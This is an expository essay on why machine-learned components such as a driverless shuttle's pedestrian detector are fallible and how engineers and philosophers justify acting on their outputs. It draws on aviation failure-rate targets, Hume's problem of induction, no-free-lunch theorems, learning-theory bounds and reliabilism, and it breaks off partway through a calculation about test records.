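# The fallibility of machine-learned components and the justification of their outputs in safety-critical systems

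## Learned components and what safety-critical systems require of them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes and radiation therapy machines. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for justifying trust in the software inside such systems, and these methods assume that somebody has written down what the software must do. No such document exists for a learned component, a part of the system that gets its behaviour from fitting a mathematical function to examples rather than from a rule written by an engineer. A learned component is fallible, meaning that it can be wrong despite all the evidence in its favour. Some learned components are almost always right, but it is still hard to say what justifies acting on the next output when an error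 could kill someone.

An output is what the component reports or commands in one case. Downstream use is any action or calculation that takes the output as an input. In aviation, a landing aid might locate the runway in a camera image and pass its position to the autopilot, which uses it to steer. In a driverless car, a detector reports "no person ahead" and the planning software maintains the car's speed. In a hospital, a program outlines a tumour on a scan and a physician uses the outline to plan the radiation dose. Harm occurs through the downstream use, which is why *Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter, treats safety as a property of whole systems and holds that software by itself cannot be unsafe. Failing to detect a person is far more serious when the output controls a car's brakes than when it is used to count passers-by for a shop.

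### Training, held-out testing and the operational design domain

Many of these components come from supervised learning. People collect a large set of inputs, such as street photographs, and attach the right answer to each, for instance a box around every person with the label "pedestrian". The component itself is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a modern vision network has millions or billions of them. A training algorithm runs the function on the examples, measures how far its answers fall from the labels, and changes the parameters slightly to shrink the error, over and over. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the standard form of the quantity that training drives down:

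Rₘ(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the function, m is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label. The loss, L, measures the discrepancy between the function's answer and the label. The result is the average loss over the available examples. The engineers want a small expected loss over all the cases the component will meet, but they cannot compute it because they have only a sample of those cases.

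A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a component will work on new ones, because a function with enough parameters can fit the training examples closely and still err on the next photograph. Developers therefore use held-out testing, in which they keep some labelled examples out of training, run the finished component on them and count the errors. If the held-out cases come from the same source as the cases in service, the share of errors estimates how often the component will err in service. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a separate team to specify and collect the test data, to reduce the risk that the training and test data have the same gaps.

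The operational design domain sets the boundary of the "same source". It is the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system, such as types of road, weather and speeds. A driver assistance system might have a domain of motorways in daylight and good weather, and it should not run outside it. But detecting fog may itself require a camera and a learned classifier, and the National Academies observe that this second component's errors then also threaten the system's safety. Even inside the domain, a car will eventually encounter a kind of vehicle that was absent from the training and test photographs. When the cases in service differ from those in training or testing (distribution shift), the test result is weaker evidence of how the system will perform, or no evidence at all.

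### How engineers justify conventional software

In a hypothetical driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre, an ordinary program controls the brakes. The engineers begin with hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition in which an accident can happen, such as the shuttle moving towards a person too fast to stop. Analysts search for hazards by working forwards from the errors each component could make and backwards from accidents. One common technique is to use a list of prompts to ask what might happen if each output in the system were late, wrong or absent.

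Engineers use the hazards to derive requirements, which describe what must happen in the world, such as the shuttle stopping before it reaches an obstacle. They then write a specification of how the software will achieve this, for example by starting full braking within a fifth of a second of a signal from the obstacle sensor. They design the critical parts to be small and isolated from the rest, and record which requirement each piece of code serves.

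Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones, so that a shuttle that meets them is safe in its surroundings. Verification establishes that the product meets those requirements. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification captures the requirements (intent), that the code implements the specification (correctness), and that any code that serves no requirement, such as unused library functions, does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

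Conventional software is still fallible. Hazard analysts overlook things, and Bloomfield and Rushby count assumptions about the environment among the most fault-prone parts of the process. Verification is more reliable because the specification and the code are both written down and can, in principle, be compared with perfect accuracy.

### What fails when data stand in for the specification

The shuttle also needs a pedestrian detector, and the engineers train a network for it. Hazard analysis is the safety practice that carries over best to a learned component. Analysts can still ask how a prediction may be wrong and what could follow from it, and *Safety* recommends asking this of every learned model. Listing the causes will be harder, since nobody can tell which mistakes are likely by inspecting a billion parameters.

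Engineers can state clear requirements for a vehicle, but not for its learned components. "Stop for people" is one such requirement for the shuttle, but a specification of its detector would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a person, and nobody knows how to write that. Instead, according to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". This specification is always incomplete, because no one can photograph every combination of person, posture, light and background. Engineers have to assume that when an input falls between known examples, the correct response falls between theirs.

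Traceability is also lost. An engineer can point to the line of code that starts the brakes, but no identifiable group of parameters corresponds to "a person in a wheelchair is a person". The innocuity check becomes equally hard. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence for bears, which nobody had required it to do. A reviewer might have found such a rule in the code of a conventional program, but a network has no line of code that contains it.

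Conventional verification, which checks a system against its specification, is therefore of little use when the training examples serve as the specification. A network can reproduce every training label and still miss the next pedestrian it encounters. Methods exist for proving some narrow properties, but the National Academies judge that they do not scale to large networks and that verification has to rely on testing. Assurance then depends more on validation, which is less exact than verification even for conventional systems. Validation requires an argument that the training examples were appropriate, correctly labelled and varied enough. For the detection of novel objects and of conditions outside the operating domain, the National Academies find that this argument rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

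They propose specifying the data more strictly. Engineers would break the domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they would set an accuracy target, the amount of data and the ways the data must vary. They would estimate how much data the target requires from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. This gives testers something definite to check and prevents training from raising accuracy on common scenes by lowering it on rare ones. However, it still specifies only the data, and leaves open what the component does in a scene that none of the scenarios cover.

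### The failure rates demanded

Aviation has the most explicit numerical requirements. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes, bases the permitted probability of a failure condition on its severity.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
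| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

*System Design and Analysis*, an older European document from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), records how regulators arrived at the last figure, one in a billion per flight hour. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aeroplane has about 100 potential failure conditions of this gravity, and divided the allowance equally among them. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the FAA's requirement that a catastrophic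 failure be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of an aircraft type. A modern fleet makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each over that life, or roughly a billion hours in total.

The number applies to a condition of the aircraft, so a single component may fail much more often if other parts catch its errors. The FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. Engineers do not demonstrate the number for software by counting failures, because that would take far longer than any test programme could run. The JAA held that the numerical method does not directly apply to software, because nobody can assess how many errors remain in a finished program. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of requirements, design and checking that grows stricter with the severity of the possible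 failure. This process suits learned components badly because it depends on steps that do not work for them.

Other fields have less strict targets, at least for now. US roads see a little over ten deaths per billion miles. One death per billion miles for a driverless car travelling at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that cutting Germany's roughly 3,200 yearly road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused the 320. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the target will be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is at least as strict as the aviation figure. For less serious harms they suggest 10⁻⁶ as modest assurance and 10⁻³ as weak, and they call all such allocations speculative.

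The National Academies compare these rates with an error rate of 5 percent, which they describe as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The comparison is loose, because the ImageNet figure counts errors per image while the others count failures per hour, and many errors do no harm. But even with a classifier ten times better, something other than the classifier would have to close a gap of more than six orders of magnitude.

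### Average accuracy and the single output

An error rate describes a long run of cases rather than a single decision, such as one to keep driving. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that statistical learning theory relies on laws of large numbers, while a deployed system encounters a finite and sometimes small number of cases, so the loss people suffer may be much larger than the expected loss. They add that the training data may contain no examples of rare cases. The component's output in those cases then depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions by which a learner prefers one rule to others that fit the same data.

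Suppose the hypothetical shuttle's pedestrian detector is tested on 10,000 independent scenes, each containing a person, and misses the person in 10 of them. Its measured miss rate is 0.1 percent. The misses may be scattered at random, or they may all be among 100 scenes of people in dark clothes at night. In the second case, the detector would miss one person in ten in those scenes, but its average miss rate would still be 0.1 percent.

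The test also measures how often the detector reports "no person ahead" when a person is there. The shuttle's decision depends on how often a person is there when the detector reports "no person ahead", which varies with how common people are. If the detector never raises a false alarm and one scene in 100 contains a person, about one "no person ahead" report in 100,000 is wrong. Outside a school, where every second scene contains a person, about one in 1,000 is wrong. The test did not measure the false alarm rate either, because it included no empty scenes.

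A miss rate of 0.1 percent is also far higher than the rates above. If the shuttle met ten people an hour, each in a scene like those of the test, it would miss one every hundred hours, which is 100,000 times the rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most misses would be harmless, because the camera takes another image a moment later and people step aside. But a detector that misses someone in one image may well miss the same person in the next.

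There are six main views of what would justify letting the shuttle drive on after the detector reports "no person ahead". The simplest is that a test record is enough if it is long enough and the trials resemble actual service. Others ask for evidence about the particular output, such as that the image is clear and close to cases the detector handles well. A statistical view is that each output should carry a calibrated uncertainty, a stated confidence that matches how often such outputs are right, so that the shuttle can slow down when confidence is low. Advocates of formal methods seek mathematical proof that the detector has a stated property for every input in a defined set. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the detector as little as possible and rely mainly on guards, separate components that check an output or action during operation and override it if it is unsafe. The broadest view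 is that justification comes from an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which reviewers then try to defeat.

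## Why no learner can be guaranteed correct beyond its data

The pedestrian detector in the hypothetical shuttle learned from a finite set of photographs, and the next image from its camera will almost certainly differ from all of them. Any justification for acting on the output "no person ahead" has to connect the cases engineers have examined with one they have not. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether any reasoning can make this connection, and computer scientists have proved theorems about it since the 1990s. Both lines of work suggest that any guarantee for a learner depends on an assumption that the examples alone cannot establish.

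### Hume's problem of induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the best-known argument about it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739, and a shorter version in 1748. One of his examples was bread. All the bread a person has eaten so far has been nourishing, so the person expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. Hume did not deny that people make such inferences, but he wanted to know what reasoning takes them from the first statement to the second. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

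1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
2. An argument for the principle must be either demonstrative, using pure reasoning alone, or probable, drawing on experience.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. There is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course and the next loaf is poisonous. So no demonstrative argument supports the principle.
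4. An argument from experience would be that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore stay uniform. That step from past to future already relies on the uniformity principle, so the argument is circular.
5. No argument supports the principle, then, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

Hume thought people make these inferences out of custom, or habit. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame cannot help expecting heat from the next one. Scholars disagree about whether he thought that inductions lack justification or only that reason does not produce them, but most readers have taken him to be a sceptic.

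The shuttle's engineers are in the same position as the person with the loaf. Their detector found the person in nearly every test scene, and they expect it to do the same on the road. They can point out that detectors with good test results have usually worked well in service, but that is also a fact about the past. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish two inferences. The model infers labels for new inputs, and people infer that the conditions of deployment will resemble the test data. The measured accuracy will hold in service only if the second inference is correct, and the test gives no evidence that it is.

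Engineers do not need certainty, and many philosophers have replied to Hume that experience can at least make a conclusion probable. In the classic calculation, by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if n out of N draws from an urn of black and white balls were white, the next draw has a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) of being white. For a detector that succeeded in all of 10,000 test scenes, the chance of failure in the next would be 1 in 10,002. But Laplace's rule assumes that the draws are independent, that the urn has a fixed proportion of white balls, and that every proportion was equally probable before the first draw. Henderson reports that most philosophers have given up trying to settle such starting probabilities by pure reasoning. Another long-standing worry is that the world may not resemble an urn.

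Donald Williams and David Stove tried to do without starting probabilities. They argued that because most large samples closely match the population they come from, a given large sample probably does too. The philosopher Ian Hacking identified the error in this type of argument. A method that is right about most samples may still be wrong about the sample in hand, and its general success does not make that particular answer credible. The shuttle's engineers have one detector and one set of test results, so they need a conclusion about those particular results, which the argument does not support.

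Other philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, accept the circle in step 4. They argue that if induction is in fact reliable, people may use it to show that it works without first proving its reliability. One objection is that counterinduction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened, passes the same test. It has mostly failed in the past, so by its own standard it will mostly succeed in the future. Papineau concedes that his argument would not convert a sceptic and values it only as a check that people's beliefs are consistent.

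### Goodman's "grue"

Even assuming that nature is uniform, a learner would still not know which patterns to extend. Somebody aged 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far but should not expect to be under 40 on the next. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem precise by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. Someone who extends the first pattern expects a new emerald examined after t to be green, while someone who extends the second expects it to be blue. Both have the same evidence and assume that unobserved emeralds resemble observed ones.

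Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the starting vocabulary. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", so the mention of a time in our definition of "grue" does not make the word artificial.

The shuttle's training photographs also fit more than one rule. Suppose that none of them shows a person holding an open umbrella. One rule reports every person, and another reports every person except those holding open umbrellas. Both fit all the photographs perfectly, but the second would miss people with open umbrellas when it rains. Deng and Varzi (2019) observe in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* that learning theory deals with Goodman's riddle by adopting Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. They object that this treats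 the simplest rule as the one most likely to be true. One of their examples is a classifier that appeared to recognise criminals from portraits with high accuracy. A rebuttal found that it was sorting the portraits by whether the person frowned, a simple rule that fitted the data but had nothing to do with crime.

Simplicity, like greenness, is also relative to a language. In English, "every person" is shorter than "every person without an umbrella". A network works with pixels and parameters, where the exception might add no complexity or even make the function simpler.

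### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published his no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning in the 1990s, and Cullen Schaffer published a version at about the same time. In these theorems, a learner is any procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling every possible input. The simplest version has two possible labels and counts only errors on inputs outside the examples. Wolpert proved that, averaged with equal weight over every possible way of labelling the inputs, every learner's expected error rate is one half, the same as random guessing.

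A small example shows why. Suppose a crude detector receives three bits that indicate, in order, whether an object ahead of the shuttle is warm, whether it is moving and whether it is tall. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. Engineers have labelled five of them, marking 100 (warm, still and short) as a person and 000, 001, 010 and 011 as not a person. The other three, 101, 110 and 111, do not appear in the data.

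Three learners train on the five labelled examples. Learner A classifies every warm object as a person. Learner B classifies only warm, still, short objects as people. Learner C classifies all warm, short objects as people, whether or not they move. Each rule fits all five examples, but the rules make different predictions for the three unseen inputs. Each of those inputs could be a person (1) or not (0), so there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the labels.

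| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | A predicts 1, 1, 1: number right | B predicts 0, 0, 0: number right | C predicts 0, 1, 0: number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The result is the same for every other learner. All eight completions agree on the five labelled inputs, so a learner receives the same examples in each and makes the same three predictions. For any one unseen input, the true label is 1 in four completions and 0 in the other four, so either prediction is right in exactly four. Across the three unseen inputs, that gives 3 × 4 = 12 correct predictions, an average of 12/8 = 1.5 per completion. The proof does not depend on what the five labels were, how the learner used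 them, or how many inputs there are. With k unseen inputs, the average is k/2.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this to cross-validation, in which developers train several candidate rules on part of the data and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most errors. In his view, cross-validation has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation. He argued that nobody can prove a difference in their performance without assumptions about the world, which leaves open whether one works better in practice.

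Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, dispute this reading, mainly by objecting to the equal weights. If every completion is equally probable, an unseen input has an even chance of being a person whatever the five labels were, and a billion labels of other inputs would not change that. Giving the completions equal weight therefore amounts to assuming that examples carry no information about other cases. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly.

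Wolpert anticipated the objection and replied that users who think the real world favours their algorithm must show it before they can claim a formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his own assumption first. They also doubt that probabilities over whole worlds mean anything here. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, equal weighting is a choice that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned as an objective standard. If they are physical chances, somebody would have to explain what process draws a world at random.

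A weaker result holds without any averaging. For every learner that takes only data as its input, there is a possible world in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the first row of the table, for example, learner A gets all three unseen inputs wrong and learner B gets all three right. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that suits some worlds and not others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as a mathematical counterpart of step 3 in Hume's argument, since we can suppose without contradiction that any given learner will fail.

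### Guarantees relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to Wolpert is that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a class of rules to choose from, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all networks with a certain layout. Engineers choose this class afresh for each task, and it supplies the inductive bias. One can ask whether such an algorithm makes good use of whatever class it receives, but it makes little sense to ask whether it works in general.

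Some learning algorithms have a provable justification. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule in a class H that makes the fewest errors on the examples. With |H| rules and m independent examples, the chosen rule's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2m)). The opposite algorithm picks the rule with the most errors, and by the same mathematics its expected error rate approaches that of the worst rule in the class as m grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to hold that the two algorithms are equally justified.

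This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. In his average world, the best and worst rules in a reasonably small class both have error rates close to one half, so there is nothing to gain from telling them apart. Outside that world, the guarantee is useful only if the class contains a good rule. The theorem does not establish that it does, so engineers have to justify their choice of class in some other way.

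A related and older guarantee shows more plainly how the examples and the assumptions combine. Suppose that some rule in H fits all m examples without error. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule in H that does so has a true error rate below e, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

The proof bounds the probability that some bad rule, meaning one with a true error rate of e or more, fits all m examples. A given bad rule labels one randomly drawn example correctly with probability at most 1 − e, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − e)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−em). The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| exp(−em). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

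For a class of 2²⁰ (about a million) rules, an error limit e of 0.01 and a failure probability d of 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/d) is 3.00, so the number of examples is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,690. Doubling the number of rules would add only 69 examples, and cutting d from one in twenty to one in a million would raise the total to about 2,770. Lowering the error limit has a much larger effect, because the number of examples is proportional to 1/e. With d at 0.05, an error limit of 10⁻⁷ per case would raise the total to about 169 million.

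The formula requires only 1,690 examples mainly because the engineers excluded almost all possible rules in advance, without using the examples. Suppose instead that each input consists of 20 bits, giving about a million possible inputs, and that the engineers allow every possible way of labelling them. The class then contains 2 to the power of 2²⁰ rules, and the formula requires about 73 million examples, roughly 70 for every possible input. A learner given that many examples would have seen practically every input and would have no need to generalise.

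The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent of one another. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 1,690 of them in under a minute, but they all show the same street and count for far fewer.
- The cases in service come from the same source as the examples, with the same frequencies. Theorists have also derived bounds for changed conditions, which need further assumptions about the change.
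- The engineers fixed the class before they looked at the examples. If they adjusted it afterwards to fit, the proof has to count all the rules they might have ended up with.
- Some rule in the class fits every example, and the labels are correct. Without this, the engineers have to fall back on the bound for empirical risk minimisation. For the same class, coming within 0.01 of the best rule's error rate then takes about 69,300 examples, and the best rule may still be poor.
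- The error rate that matters is an average over all cases, with every error counting the same.

The probability d refers to the drawing of the examples, so with d at 0.05, up to one training set in twenty may mislead the learner. Engineers cannot tell from the set itself whether theirs is misleading. Hacking makes the same point about samples.

Modern networks fit this scheme badly. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, and the formula requires more than two billion examples for an error limit of 0.01. The formula is still true but has no practical use, since networks often perform well with far fewer examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge the problem. Networks can represent practically any continuous function, so the class rules out almost nothing. The bias seems to come from the training algorithm, which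 adjusts the parameters in small steps and tends to settle on functions that are simple in some sense. The class the engineers chose therefore can't be cleanly separated from an algorithm with a proven guarantee. The shuttle's detector is a network of this type, so the engineers cannot write down the assumption they would need to defend.

Held-out testing avoids the problem of class size because it tests a single finished rule instead of a whole class of rules. It still assumes that cases are drawn independently from a source that does not change, and Spelda and Stritecky stress that these assumptions are themselves inductive. Evidence that the source has not changed comes from past observations of it, so a statistical justification based on these assumptions already relies on the inference from past to future that Hume questioned.

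### Errors that more examples cannot remove

So far, every input has had one correct label. Often there is none, because the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose that at dusk the shuttle's camera records a distant person and a distant post as identical patches of grey pixels, and that 20 of every 100 such patches show a person. A detector that applies a fixed rule gives the same output for all 100, so it is wrong 20 times if that output is "no person" and 80 times if it is "person".

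In general, if an input x shows a person with probability p(x), the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve on x is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). The average of this quantity over all inputs is the irreducible error. If ambiguous patches like the one at dusk make up one input in a thousand, the detector's overall error rate is at least 0.0002 because of them alone. More training examples would let the engineers estimate the figure of 20 in 100 more precisely, but would not lower it.

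Learning theorists allow for this possibility by relating inputs to labels through a probability distribution instead of a fixed rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the learner then has something left to estimate even for inputs it has already seen. Once the same patch has appeared with both labels, no rule can fit every example, so the guarantee for rules that do no longer applies. The bound for empirical risk minimisation still applies, but it compares the chosen rule with the best rule in the class, whose error rate includes the irreducible error.

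The error is irreducible only relative to the input. A heat sensor might distinguish the person from the post, and so might the same camera a few seconds later from closer range. Some uncertainty remains whatever sensors are used. Two people may stand at a kerb in the same posture, but only one steps into the road. If the difference depends on something they have not yet decided, no earlier measurement can capture it.

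Minimising errors also does not necessarily minimise harm. Always answering "no person" on the ambiguous patch makes the fewest errors, but it misses every person in it. A shuttle that slows down for all such patches would be wrong four times as often but hit fewer people. Engineers can therefore make a system safer by choosing which errors it makes, without removing the errors.

### How philosophers have tried to support the assumptions

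Every guarantee rests on an assumption about the world, and Hume's question applies to any defence of that assumption. Karl Popper accepted that Hume's argument has no solution, but he thought science could manage without one because, in his view, scientists do not reason inductively. In his account, they propose bold hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and discard the hypotheses whose predictions fail. The logic is deductive throughout, since one false prediction refutes the hypothesis that implies it.

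The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that refutation does not tell anyone how to act, because many contradictory hypotheses remain unrefuted at any time. The five labelled inputs do not refute the rules of learners A, B or C, yet the shuttle must either brake for a warm, tall, still object or not. Popper said that past tests "corroborate" some unrefuted hypotheses better than others, but relying on the better corroborated hypothesis for the next case still appears to be induction. Testing to refute is a good way to find a detector's faults, but it does not explain why a detector that has survived the tests deserves trust in the next scene.

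In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) denies that there is any general rule of induction to justify. He argues that facts about a particular domain support the inductions made within it. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample of a pure metal can be confident about other samples, because samples of the same element share a structure. One sample of wax would not support such a conclusion, although the inference has the same form. Elliott Sober had earlier identified a mistake in Hume's reasoning along similar lines. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that all inductions need the same one.

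This account fits engineering practice well. The shuttle's engineers rely on facts such as the range of human heights, the optics of the camera and the layout of the streets on the route, rather than on the uniformity of nature as a whole. They can investigate each of these facts. Norton adds that people can assess and control the risk in an induction by examining the facts behind it.

The main objection is that somebody learned those facts by induction too, from other facts that need support in turn, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Norton maintains that the regress ends harmlessly, but Sober thought that the sceptical conclusion remained. In a later book, Norton adds that if his theory fails to halt the regress, it does no worse than every other account of induction. That may be true, but it defends the theory, not any particular inference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude more modestly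 that anyone who traces the assumptions behind a learning algorithm soon reaches beliefs that no algorithm produced, such as beliefs about cameras and streets. Machine learning then inherits the ordinary problem of induction, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen it.

Hans Reichenbach asked only whether induction is the best available bet. He argued that if the frequency of an event settles in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually find it, and that if it never settles, no method will. He compared this to a fisherman in unknown waters, who may as well cast his net. Henderson cites Marc Lange's objection that the fisherman loses nothing by trying. But the shuttle's passengers and the people on its route could lose a great deal in the short run, about which Reichenbach's argument guarantees nothing.

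Gerhard Schurz has improved on Reichenbach with a result that also covers the short run. His method, meta-induction, averages the predictions of all the available methods, giving more weight to those that have succeeded more often. After n rounds with k competing methods, its success rate is at most 1.78√(ln k / n) below that of the best method, whatever sequence of events occurs. Spelda and Stritecky consider this kind of optimality the only viable justification for relying on a learned model, because nobody can justify a claim of reliability without circularity. The proof does not assume uniformity, but it guarantees only that meta-induction will stay close to the best method available. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, its success rate can still be up to 2.7 percentage points below the best method's, and if all ten are poor at spotting people at night, the combination may be equally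 poor.

### Fallible components and unreliable ones

A component can be fallible without being unreliable, or often wrong. Hume's argument shows that every induction is fallible, because the next case can always differ from the earlier ones without contradiction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that we can also suppose, without contradiction, that inductions are unlikely to succeed. Nobody can therefore prove from pure reasoning that a learned component has a low error rate.

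A learner can have a low error rate even without such a proof. Hume's argument applied to bread in 1739 and still applies, yet bread has almost always nourished people since. Wolpert's theorem is also compatible with good performance, because it averages over all possible worlds and the shuttle operates in only one. If every warm object on the shuttle's route is a person, learner A makes no errors there, and its failures in the other seven rows of the table never occur.

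The finite-class guarantee sets no lower limit on the error rate either. With enough independent examples from the right source, and a class that contains a rule to fit them, engineers can make e as small as they like. Irreducible error does set a limit, but that limit depends on the sensors and may be very low for a clear image at close range. These arguments give no reason to expect the shuttle's detector to miss many people, but they do give a reason to ask which assumptions lie behind any claim that it will miss fewer than one in a million, and how far anyone has checked them.

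## The view that a tested track record justifies an output

On the simplest view of learned components, a good test record justifies acting on their outputs, just as a record justifies relying on a thermometer or a drug. A nurse who reads 39.2 degrees on a thermometer can conclude that the patient has a fever without explaining the physics of the sensor, because thermometers of that type have agreed with better instruments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They were justified because patients who took it had felt better than patients who did not. On this view, if a detector has found people in nearly every scene of a large and realistic test, the shuttle may act on its next output, even though nobody can follow the arithmetic behind it.

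### Reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this view a general form in 1979. In his theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A reliable process can sometimes fail, so the theory is compatible with Hume's point that any induction can go wrong. In Goldman's example of an espresso machine, a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

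The theory suits machine learning because engineers can measure reliability. Vandenburgh (2023) points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that if someone believes whatever a model reports, the probability that the belief is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computers and called the result computational reliabilism. They were writing about simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. If justification required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results. They concluded that the justification has to come from outside the computation, and named four sources:

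- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no way to measure the difference.

In Goldman's theory, a person who relies on a reliable process is justified even without grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for the simulation itself, but they also require reasons for trusting the methods used to show that it is reliable, such as a verification procedure. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. If the shuttle's detector missed only one person in a billion, its outputs would be justified in Goldman's sense even if nobody knew that figure. The added requirement matters a great deal here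 because a regulator who has to approve the shuttle needs grounds for believing the figure.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning. Durán holds that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs in cases that may not have occurred yet, and so is "not merely a matter of track record". A good record is evidence of this propensity, and so are other "reliability indicators": sound technical practice, a basis in established science, and scrutiny by a community of researchers. He compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because of the laws of optics, the training of its users, and other scientists' ability to reject an observation.

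One of Durán's examples is a classifier that sorted portraits into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48 percent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing its outputs. His version of reliabilism requires more than a high score, and no theory of crime supports a judgement based on facial features alone.

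*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) concludes that a system's reliability gives people defeasible reasons (reasons that later evidence can overturn) to act on its outputs and use them in further deliberation. This standard is reasonable for the thermometer. Whether it is enough for the shuttle depends on how low an error rate a track record can establish.

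### What a test record can establish

The shuttle's hypothetical detector missed the person in 10 of 10,000 test scenes, a measured miss rate of 0.1 percent. A somewhat worse detector could have had the same result by luck. Statisticians allow for luck by finding the miss rate at which 10 or fewer misses would occur only 5 percent of the time. Here that rate is about 0.17 percent, or an average of 17 misses per 10,000 scenes. The engineers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is below 0.17 percent.

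The calculation is simpler when there are no failures. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

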